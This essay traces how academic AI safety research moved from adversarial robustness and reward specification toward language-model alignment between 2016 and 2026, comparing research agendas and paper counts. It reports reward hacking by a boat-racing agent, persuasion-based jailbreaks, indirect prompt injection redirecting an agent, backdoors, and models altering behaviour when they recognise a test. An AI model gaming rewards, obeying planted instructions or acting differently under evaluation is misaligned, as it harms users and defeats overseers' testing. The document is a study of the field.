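# How academic AI safety research moved from robustness to language-model alignment, 2016 to 2026

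## What academic safety research studied before and after 2022

AI safety research is technical work that aims to find, prevent or limit unintended behaviour in artificial-intelligence systems. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls the term a catch-all without clearly defined boundaries. On the usual account, university researchers in the field before about 2022 mostly studied image classifiers, which label pictures, and agents that learn by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. By 2026 most of them studied language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

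Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, which use a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly as the network processes data, so that its errors shrink or its reward grows.

How much of the work before 2022 counts as safety research depends on the definition. A broad definition includes robustness, uncertainty and explanation for any machine-learning model, while a narrow one includes only work on misalignment, misuse or loss of control in highly capable systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for a broad definition. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, gathered up to November 2023, and found groups of work on safe control of learning agents, on classifiers that tolerate noisy data, and on attacks against neural networks. The narrow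 definition would exclude much of this work, leaving less safety research from before 2022. Some of the apparent move toward language models could therefore be a change in what people call safety.

### The earlier problems

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed every pixel value in a photograph by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. A person can't see the difference, but the network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (described in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

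Goodfellow and his co-authors explained the effect using a simple model that multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel changes by a tiny amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the total rises by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. Each change is invisible, but an image has so many pixels that the sum can be large enough to change the model's answer. They argued that neural networks behave enough like this simple model for the same method to work on them. In a test on handwritten digits, with larger changes that still left the digits readable, one network misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Including such images in the training data reduced the error rate to 17.9%, though the network remained very confident in its remaining mistakes. Adversarial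 robustness, meaning how well a model keeps working on inputs chosen to make it fail, became a research topic of its own.

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models on X-rays from two American hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They measured how often a model scored a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, where guessing would give 0.5. The model trained on both systems reached 0.931 on new patients from those systems and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

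The team traced the drop in performance to different pneumonia rates at the two training hospitals, where 34.2% of X-rays showed pneumonia at one and 1.2% at the other. A network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A model could therefore do well on the pooled data partly by recognising the hospital, which did not help with the Indiana X-rays. When the team evened out the pneumonia rates, the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana was no longer statistically detectable. The evidence has limits. The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, performance dropped significantly in only three of five comparisons, and the screening task was simulated, with no patients at stake. Researchers call the general problem distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data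 it is used on. Aleksander Madry, a machine-learning researcher, discussed it alongside adversarial examples and tampered training data in a talk on the failures that worried him most.

The third example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the course, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) later used the same game to explain how points meant to help an agent along can change which behaviour is best, so that circling is the best strategy under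 the rewards the agent is given.

Reward specification is the task of writing or learning a reward that captures what people want a system to do. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the stated reward without doing what the designers intended, as the boat did. Safe reinforcement learning, a related line of work, trains an agent to earn reward while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. In the boat race, that limit might be a cap on collisions. Researchers treat the two problems separately because a cap would have made the circling less destructive but would not have got the boat to the finish.

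### How developers make a language model

A language model begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains a network on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before. For leading models, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result, called a base model, continues text plausibly. If someone types a question, the model may continue with an answer, or with more questions of the kind that would appear on the same web page.

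The next stage, post-training, makes the model more useful and better behaved. Its best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of outputs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

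1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model toward higher scores. No person judged answers in this step, because the reward model stood in for the contractors.

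The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also invented facts less often, though it showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. Ouyang and his co-authors say they matched the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any wider notion of human values. In most of the later literature, language-model alignment means making a language model behave as its developers and users intend. Deciding whose intentions should count when developers and users disagree is a separate and harder problem.

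### The later problems

Post-training also teaches chatbots to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its training taught it to refuse. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) reported in *Call Me A Jerk* that tactics people use to persuade one another also make a model more likely to comply. The group repeated the work in 2026 with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, reported that across 126,000 conversations, adding a persuasion tactic raised the models' compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% on requests they should have refused. The compliance rate without persuasion, about a third, is as notable as the increase. The effect of persuasion was weaker than in the 2025 study.

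A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or email. Combining reading with acting creates a weakness that a plain chatbot mostly lacks. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model as a single stream of text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts have authority. Prompt injection is text hidden in material a model reads that the model obeys as an instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls this form "indirect" to distinguish it from malicious instructions typed by the user. In *AgentVigil* (2025), researchers asked an agent to look through customer reviews on a copy of a shopping site. A single planted review sent the agent to web addresses its user had never mentioned.

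In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a colleague (2026) looked for instructions to language models planted on the public web, rather than in a staged test. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Many of the people who planted them were not criminals, and some wanted to keep AI companies from using their content or to detect automated visitors. The team then had 13 models summarise affected pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the planted instructions in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text, and in around 1% or less when the page's structure was left in place. These rates are low for summarising, but a rare mistake can do more damage when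 the model is an agent with access to someone's email.

What researchers can study in a language model depends on their access to it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them and change them. API-only access means using a model through a company's interface, which returns outputs but no parameters or internal states. A persuasion study needs only the interface. The method behind the panda picture requires the network's internals, because the attacker has to calculate which way to change each pixel. Most interpretability research, which studies what a model's internal computations represent and do, also requires access to the internals. Evaluations, which systematically test what a model can do and how it fails, are possible with either kind of access, though having the parameters allows deeper ones.

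The old and new problems are more alike than the change of system suggests. Jailbreaks and prompt injections, like adversarial examples, are inputs designed to make a model fail, and Bengio and his co-authors define robustness to include withstanding malicious users. RLHF is even more directly connected to the earlier work. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, and the 2016 post about the boat had already proposed human feedback as a remedy for badly specified rewards. Counts of papers by topic therefore depend on how such work is classified. Reward specification seems to fade after 2022 if RLHF is counted under language models, but the topic may have had its best years since then if RLHF is counted as part of it.

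### Outline, 2016 to 2026

- **2016.** *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sets out a list of practical research problems for learning systems.
- **2017.** Paul Christiano and colleagues use human feedback to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents.
- **2021.** *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* offers a newer list.
- **March 2022.** OpenAI describes InstructGPT.
- **November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
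- **2023.** Meta's LLaMA models become the first widely used open-weight language models of the chatbot period.
- **2023.** Researchers demonstrate indirect prompt injection against applications built on language models.
- **November 2023.** Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, which leads to a series of international scientific reports.
- **July 2025.** Meincke and colleagues publish their first persuasion study.
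- **February 2026.** The second *International AI Safety Report* appears, with a scope limited to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous edition had also covered bias, privacy and copyright.

### What the evidence has to settle

The rise in papers on language models could have come from existing researchers changing subject or from new ones arriving. Christiano worked on human feedback for Atari agents and later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, so he appears to have carried a method from one system to another. Robert Cialdini, who is known for his work on how people influence each other, co-wrote the persuasion studies with several business-school researchers, and this group did not come from image classification. These few cases show that both routes exist, but they prove little about the whole field, and Christiano's comes from a company rather than a university.

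A topic's share of papers can fall while the number of papers on it grows, so percentages alone can't show whether researchers abandoned the older topics. If a hypothetical field published 100 papers in one year, 60 of them on image robustness, and 1,000 papers some years later, 200 of them on image robustness, the topic's share would fall from 60% to 20% even though its output more than tripled.

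ChatGPT is the obvious candidate for the cause of this change. Open-weight models are another, because they gave universities models whose internals they could examine. Funders' priorities and the cost of computing may also have mattered. Language-model alignment was already a research subject when ChatGPT was released, since InstructGPT had come out eight months earlier, but ChatGPT may well have multiplied the number of people working on it. Its effect is harder to separate from that of open-weight models, because the first widely used ones followed within months and a yearly count of papers would not distinguish the two.

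Each kind of evidence about why the field changed has different strengths and limits. Agendas and funding calls show what people intended to study, and the reasons they gave, before anyone knew how things would turn out. Counts of papers can show when a change happened and how large it was, but not why. Researchers can explain their reasons, but they may misremember, and people who left the field are seldom asked. Timing can rule out some causes, since an event in 2023 cannot explain a rise that began in 2021, but it cannot settle which of two events a few months apart was responsible. Experiments can establish a mechanism, for instance that a certain kind of study is impossible without a model's weights, but they cannot show how the field would have developed without ChatGPT.

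## The problem lists of 2016 and 2021

A research agenda lists problems that its authors think other people should work on. The 2016 and 2021 agendas both appeared before ChatGPT, and nobody had to follow them.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five problems related to accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Only two of the six authors, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley, gave a university as their affiliation. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI. The group thought that talk of superintelligent machines could make the discussion of accidents needlessly speculative, and wanted problems that machine-learning researchers could start experimenting on immediately.

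"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated all five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Two of the problems arise when designers give the robot the wrong objective. If it earns reward only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because going round takes longer, which is a negative side effect. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision, which is reward hacking. Scalable oversight concerns an objective that is right but impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a lost phone, but it can't ask the staff about every object. The other two problems come from the learning process. Safe exploration means trying things out without causing a disaster, so the robot may experiment with mopping but must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distributional shift would arise if a robot trained in an office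 had to clean a factory floor.

The authors proposed a first experiment for each problem.

- For side effects, an agent moves a block through a room full of vases, with a new random layout each time. The test is whether it learns to avoid the vases when nobody has told it to.
- For reward hacking, researchers build simulated worlds in which an agent can distort its own perception so that it appears to be succeeding. They then look for training methods that keep it working on the real task.
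- For scalable oversight, the agent learns to balance a pole while seeing its reward on a random 10% of attempts. It should learn nearly as fast as an agent that always sees the reward. Atari games come next, with the agent asking for its score at a few well-chosen moments.
- For safe exploration, a set of toy worlds contains varied pitfalls that a careful agent could predict.
- For distributional shift, a speech recogniser trained on a standard dataset has to judge correctly how unsure it is about noisy or accented speech.

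None of these involves a model that writes text.

Some of the problems were hard even to state. If a robot is trained with the obvious penalty for side effects, one that grows with the distance *d*(*s*, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*, and its initial state, *s*₀, it will resist every change to the room, including those made by people. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered comparing the room with how it would be if the robot had stood still. That comparison ignores changes that would have happened anyway, but standing still isn't always harmless, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues didn't settle on a formula and described their ideas as preliminary.

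"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left attacks on machine-learning systems to the related field of security, so adversarial examples were not one of its five problems. It also left deliberate misuse and transparency to related fields, and transparency covers most of what researchers now call interpretability. Adversarial examples do appear in its discussion of reward hacking, because an agent can exploit the errors of a neural network that computes its reward. The paper mentions language models only in passing, as systems that might confidently produce offensive text.

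### Four areas in 2021

Five years later, in 2021, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They listed twelve problems in four areas and called the list a revised and expanded collection. Steinhardt and Schulman had also co-written the earlier list.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) uses robustness to cover both rare, extreme events and deliberate attacks. Its main example of a rare event is a self-driving car that meets an odd stop sign, such as one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. The paper also urges researchers to look beyond attacks that make changes too small to see, since someone disguising a malicious program doesn't need to make it look like a harmless one.

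The research problems in monitoring are building detectors for unusual inputs and new kinds of misuse, getting models to report their confidence and beliefs honestly, and searching models for hidden functions. A hidden function may be a backdoor, a fault that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a chosen trigger, or it may be a dangerous ability that the developers never noticed.

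The 2021 list divides alignment into five parts: learning human values, turning them into action, proxy gaming, value clarification and unintended consequences. Proxy gaming is another name for reward hacking, and the example is again the burning boat from OpenAI's 2016 post. Systemic safety means using machine learning to make the environment around AI systems safer, through better defences against cyberattacks and better forecasts for people making decisions in a crisis.

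Language models appear in much of this list, though it isn't organised around them. Hendrycks and colleagues complained that these models give fluent explanations that are entirely made up, and that they repeat more misconceptions as they grow. They observed that GPT-3 learned arithmetic as it was scaled up, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so, and they asked large research groups to start scanning models for dangerous abilities. They also warned that careful prompting might get a future model to explain how to build a bomb, that people might train models further for hacking, and that a model rewarded for human approval might learn to deceive. This wording dates from June 2022 at the latest, five months before ChatGPT, so the turn toward language models had already begun by then, at least among people who wrote agendas. In 2021, though, these models were still one subject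 among others, including cars, face recognition and malware detectors.

### What became of the problems

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) covers only language models. It lists 18 challenges in three groups: scientific understanding of the models, methods for developing and deploying them, and social questions such as whose values a model should have. It also includes more than 200 research questions, each about the size of a dissertation, and is written mainly for newcomers and junior researchers. Most of its roughly 40 authors worked at universities, so it is a far more academic document than the 2016 list. They knew of one earlier agenda devoted entirely to language models, by Kenton and colleagues in 2021, and thought it too narrow.

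Many of the problems on the earlier lists carried over to language models with a change of setting. Language models also brought some new problems, though Anwar and colleagues wrote that there were many the earlier lists did not discuss. The table follows the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), then three subjects that the paper left to related fields.

| Subject in 2016 | In the 2021 list | In work on language models |
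|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Kept, as unintended consequences | Agents that do damage because an instruction in ordinary language left something out |
| Reward hacking | Kept, as proxy gaming | Agents that meet the letter of a task; chatbots that flatter the people judging them |
| Scalable oversight | No heading; parts survive under honesty and proxy gaming | A heading again: how people, or other models, can check work that is costly to judge |
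| Safe exploration | No heading; a trace survives in advice to obey constraints and avoid irreversible actions | Largely dropped; its nearest relative is confining agents to closed-off test environments |
| Distributional shift | Split between rare events, anomaly detection and calibrated confidence | Further training that generalises unpredictably; tests that fail to predict behaviour in real use |
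| Security (a related field) | Added, as adversarial robustness and backdoors | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoned training data |
| Misuse (a related field) | Added, under monitoring | Tests for dangerous abilities; methods for making a model forget them |
| Transparency (a related field) | No heading; part of the search for hidden functions | Interpretability |

In 2016, scalable oversight meant training an agent when people can check only a fraction of what it does. Amodei and colleagues suggested, among other approaches, training a second model to predict the reward, as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT. The 2021 list had no heading for scalable oversight, though Hendrycks and colleagues still wanted ways to verify statements that people can't check in reasonable time. The heading returned in 2024, and by 2026 scalable oversight had become a practical concern inside companies that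 use AI systems to oversee other AI systems.

Safe exploration is the clearest example of a problem on the 2016 list that was later dropped. Language models probably need it less, because they learn most of what they know from existing text, and a bad answer during training harms nobody if nobody acts on it. The argument is weaker for agents, since an agent that experiments with a real email account can do serious damage.

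Neither early list has an entry for prompt injection. The attackers they describe alter an input or tamper with training data. Anwar and colleagues gave a subsection to the confusion over which instructions have authority, which makes prompt injection possible. The early lists also don't discuss safeguards that anyone can remove from a downloaded model. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues noted that a system open only to queries may be easier to defend, but they didn't ask what restricted access would mean for outside researchers.

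Another recent worry, that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, was already on the 2021 list, with precedents from outside machine learning. Simulated organisms in one experiment evolved to "play dead" while being monitored, and Volkswagen built cars that evaded emissions tests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, some leading models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour because of it. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being tested that the results could not count as reliable evidence of alignment.

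### A narrower field by 2026

The later agendas also changed the scope of the field. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries in April of that year. It names over a dozen sources, including Anwar's agenda and documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not the 2016 list. A second meeting in May 2026 produced the new edition, which added societal resilience to the existing areas of risk assessment, development and control. Societal resilience means preparing for the failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop. It overlaps with systemic safety in the 2021 list, since both call for AI tools that find and repair weak points in software.

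The larger change is in scope. The 2026 edition covers general-purpose systems and excludes narrow ones such as self-driving cars. Research on the upside-down stop sign would have counted as robustness work in 2021 but falls outside the 2026 agenda. The new priorities include testing open-weight models, which can be downloaded, by retraining them to cause harm, defending agents against hidden instructions, and keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough for people to monitor. By the 2026 edition's estimate, open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, which helps explain why they had become a separate priority.

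### Whether the lists directed academic work

Later papers drew on the 2016 list. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes small test environments for four of the list's five problems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, calls the list a landmark and uses the five problems to explain AI safety. Side effects became a small research topic. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites the list, and Hendrycks and his co-authors point to further work in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020). *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) arranges its approaches to safety under the four headings of the 2021 list, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes both lists together.

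A citation shows that a researcher knew of a list, but not that the list changed what they worked on. For example, AI Safety Gridworlds, the paper that introduced the DeepMind environments, credits only side effects to the 2016 list. It traces distributional shift to a 2009 work, safe exploration to a 2014 work, and reward hacking to the boat-race post. Concrete Problems in AI Safety, which presented the 2016 list, itself calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems. To a fair extent, the list collected problems that other people had already started on. A grant call that adopted its headings would be stronger evidence of influence, because funding can change what a laboratory does.

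There is better evidence that the lists did not direct research. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published their work on adversarial examples in 2014, two years before the first list, which left the topic to another field. Research on it flourished anyway. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues rated how neglected each of their twelve problems was. Adversarial robustness was the only one they placed among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Unintended consequences, the successor to the side effects that Amodei's group had put first, was among the three with few papers. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the ratings are rough, but if the 2016 list had steered academic research, they would probably be closer to the reverse. Without the list, though, side effects might have attracted no papers at all.

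This evidence better supports the more modest claim that the lists gave existing work a safety purpose. In 2021, the argument was that if a neural network learns what people want and scores an agent's behaviour, the agent will exploit any mistake in the scoring, much as an attacker exploits a classifier's mistakes. The scoring network therefore has to withstand the agent. A researcher who had spent years on adversarial images could accept that argument and continue the same experiments, which would now count as safety research.

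The 2024 agenda has already shaped how others measure the field. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 research topics, drawn particularly from Anwar's list, for importance and for how much $10 million could achieve in two years. Of 515 people invited, 53 took part. Tests for dangerous abilities made up six of the ten highest-rated topics, and oversight of language-model agents came fourth. Between three and nine people rated each of the top five topics. The team had mainly invited researchers whose papers it cited as examples of the topics. Because of how the topics and respondents were chosen, the survey was very unlikely to find much enthusiasm for work on image classifiers, whatever academics were working on. The team addressed its recommendations to funders.

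## What counts of published papers show

Published papers record the work researchers finished, whether or not it was on the agendas. Several teams have counted safety papers, and those that tracked the counts over several years all found fast growth. They disagree about which topics grew, mainly because they define safety differently.

A team counting papers has to choose a corpus (the papers it will search), a definition of safety, and a classifier (the people or software that decide whether each paper fits the definition). These choices can greatly change the count. In one comparison, a team with a narrow definition accepted only about a quarter of the papers that another team had called safety research.

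### The field before ChatGPT

One of the more detailed studies of the earlier field is CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022). Toner and Acharya used a map of the scientific literature that clusters papers by which ones cite each other. They looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be as well as how to meet it.

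A keyword search found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used one of the search terms and at least half were about AI. The researchers read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of these and dropped every cluster where less than 40% of the sample looked relevant. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

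| Area | Clusters | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 33% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 27% |

The largest cluster held 4,406 papers, almost all of them about making adversarial examples or defending against them. The robustness clusters contained almost nothing from before 2014, then grew slowly from about 2015 and quickly from about 2017. This growth fits the usual account of the period, but the 5,004 interpretability papers fit it less well. Interpretability was already a large subject before language models, although people often describe it as having arrived with them. The most-cited paper in the interpretability clusters, by Zeiler and Fergus in 2014, was about networks that classify images. Researchers later turned to a different kind of network.

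Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" off their keyword list because researchers use the phrase throughout machine learning, so their figures probably understate work on that problem. They also rejected a cluster about language-processing models, although some of its papers were about how such models represent language. The table therefore leaves out a few researchers who were studying the insides of language models before ChatGPT. Toner and Acharya call their work exploratory, and estimate that 4% to 21% of the papers in each robustness and interpretability cluster aren't about safety.

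Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put the topics in a different order. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential works to find more. That gave them 2,783 candidates. They excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, that applied only to one narrow use, or that gave no clear need for safe AI as a motive, which left the 383. They then sorted these by the risk each one addressed. From most to least common, the risks were:

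1. noise and outliers in the data;
2. lack of monitoring, which includes networks whose workings nobody can follow;
3. system misspecification, or misunderstanding what a system is for;
4. lack of control enforcement, which includes agents whose goals don't match people's preferences;
5. unsafe exploration;
6. adversarial attacks;
7. data that change over time;
8. undesirable behaviour, mostly theoretical work on agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction.

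Adversarial attacks ranked sixth, although they dominated the robustness papers in CSET's map. The requirement about motive probably explains the difference. Researchers can present a paper on fooling an image classifier as a contribution to computer security or to the theory of neural networks without mentioning safe AI, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would have excluded such a paper. CSET's method included these papers if they cited one another. Noisy data ranked high partly because of the search term "robust", which statisticians use for methods that tolerate bad data.

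Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh closed their search on November 1, 2023. Peer review takes months, so they can hardly have included much work that ChatGPT prompted. They did include the InstructGPT paper, as a representative example of research on control enforcement. Their review is best used as a description of the field before ChatGPT.

### Growth under a broad definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which works with CSET's analysts, produced a much larger count. It defines safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal harmful side effects. The definition includes robustness, explanation, reward specification, alignment with human values, bias and testing. It excludes most research on privacy, arguments about what fairness ought to mean, and research agendas.

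ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that about 45,000 AI safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023. Output grew by 312% over the period, to about four times its starting level, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too. To identify safety articles, CSET staff labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules for recognising safety papers, many of them keyword searches, and kept those that were right about at least 74% of the papers they flagged. It used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on the labels, and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database.

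The growth figure is uncertain. ETO considered publication year as one of the clues for its rules. If the rules treated recent papers as more likely to be about safety, the method produced some of the growth. The figures also changed between editions. In the first edition, which covered 2018 to 2023, 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had an American author. In the newer edition, which covers 2019 to 2024, 11,829 did. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number, so ETO has presumably changed its database or its classifier. ETO asks readers to treat all these numbers as estimates.

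A broad count like this also can't show a move toward language models, because a paper on protecting an image classifier and one on protecting a chatbot each add one to the total.

### Growth under a narrow definition

Two newer counts use a narrow definition and cover conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their best work. Conferences referee papers much as journals do. A count released in 2026 covers 55,794 papers that three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, and labeled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as being about the safety of frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones.

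Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted safety papers to find out how the field treats race, starting from 69,290 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. One language model sorted every paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, and kept doubtful cases as safety candidates. A second model read the 3,172 candidates more carefully and dropped those in which safety was only a side note, leaving 2,182. Only eight of these mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

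| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers, ten conferences | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

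The two series are very close, but they aren't independent. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied about 59% of Silva's papers, and both teams used DeepSeek language models. If those models wrongly label papers as safety research whenever an abstract mentions alignment, for example, both counts contain the same error.

Silva tested for this by having a model from a different family, Google's Gemma, repeat the work on a sample. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper. Since most papers passed the second test, the models would often have agreed on it by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. One of the study's authors then settled 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original labels in 96.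 The errors in the first sorting were all papers kept that the author would have dropped. These errors and disagreements seem too small to produce a rise from 34 papers to 1,282.

Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, a factor of about 83. Some of this rise comes from the conferences themselves, which grew from 2,701 accepted papers to 12,249, a factor of about 4.5. Safety's share of accepted papers rose by a factor of about 18, so the number of safety papers would have grown about that much even if the conferences had stayed the same size. The factors of 83 and 18 are shaky because they start from only nine papers.

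The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having increased safety's share of papers, but doesn't prove that it did. The share at the three conferences had already risen to 1.0% in 2022, when all the papers were chosen before ChatGPT came out, though that was only 48 papers. The share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024. Because peer review takes months, researchers must have done most of the work for the 2024 papers during 2023, when they had both ChatGPT and the first widely used open-weight models.

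### How a definition can create a shift

Silva's scope rules classify research on adversarial attacks as safety if the target is a language model or an agent, but as reliability if the target is a narrow vision model, such as one that only classifies images. Suppose a university group spent 2020 protecting a traffic-sign classifier from misleading stickers and 2025 protecting a chatbot from jailbreaks. Under ETO's definition, the group worked on safety in both years, while under Silva's it took up safety research sometime after the 2020 project.

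The same rule can make research appear to grow when it hasn't. Suppose researchers published 1,000 robustness papers in 2020, 20 of them on language models, and 1,000 in 2025, 700 of them on language models. The amount of robustness research would be unchanged, but the number of papers counted as safety would rise from 20 to 700. A narrow count therefore doesn't distinguish people who moved from image models to language models from people who are new to the subject. It also can't show whether work on image classifiers shrank. Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples is better evidence for that.

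A broader count by Roytburg and Miller (2025) gives some idea of the size of the effect. Their paper, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together. It found that they mostly don't, with 83% of co-authorship links joining people in the same field. They started from 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. In a test on hand-labelled papers, the safety terms matched about 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the papers that weren't about safety. They therefore had a language model check every match, which left 6,442 papers. They defined safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved.

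Of the papers Silva found in both corpora, Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 as safety. The narrower method classified those papers as follows.

| Class under the narrow definition | Papers (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 514 | 27.3% |
| Reliability and explanation | 583 | 31.0% |
| General machine learning | 604 | 32.1% |
| Ethics | 181 | 9.6% |

The two methods agreed much better about ethics, where 81% of the papers kept their label, so the disagreement is mainly about which papers count as safety. The 583 reliability papers are largely the robustness and explanation research that made up so much of the field before 2022. The 604 under general machine learning are harder to interpret. Silva describes them as papers that use the vocabulary of safety in another sense, and gives the example of conservative reinforcement learning, which trains agents to be cautious about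 choices they have little data on. Some safe reinforcement learning papers could easily have ended up there too. If so, the narrow definition removes part of both older traditions, the research on image classifiers and the research on learning agents.

Silva chose the narrow definition deliberately, because companies use a similar one to decide which risks require them to act, and Silva wanted to see which harms such a definition leaves out. It suits that purpose better than it suits a history of the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses different categories, listing safety, security and robustness as three separate parts of responsible AI. A count that followed its headings would exclude robustness work from safety, whether it concerned chatbots or cameras.

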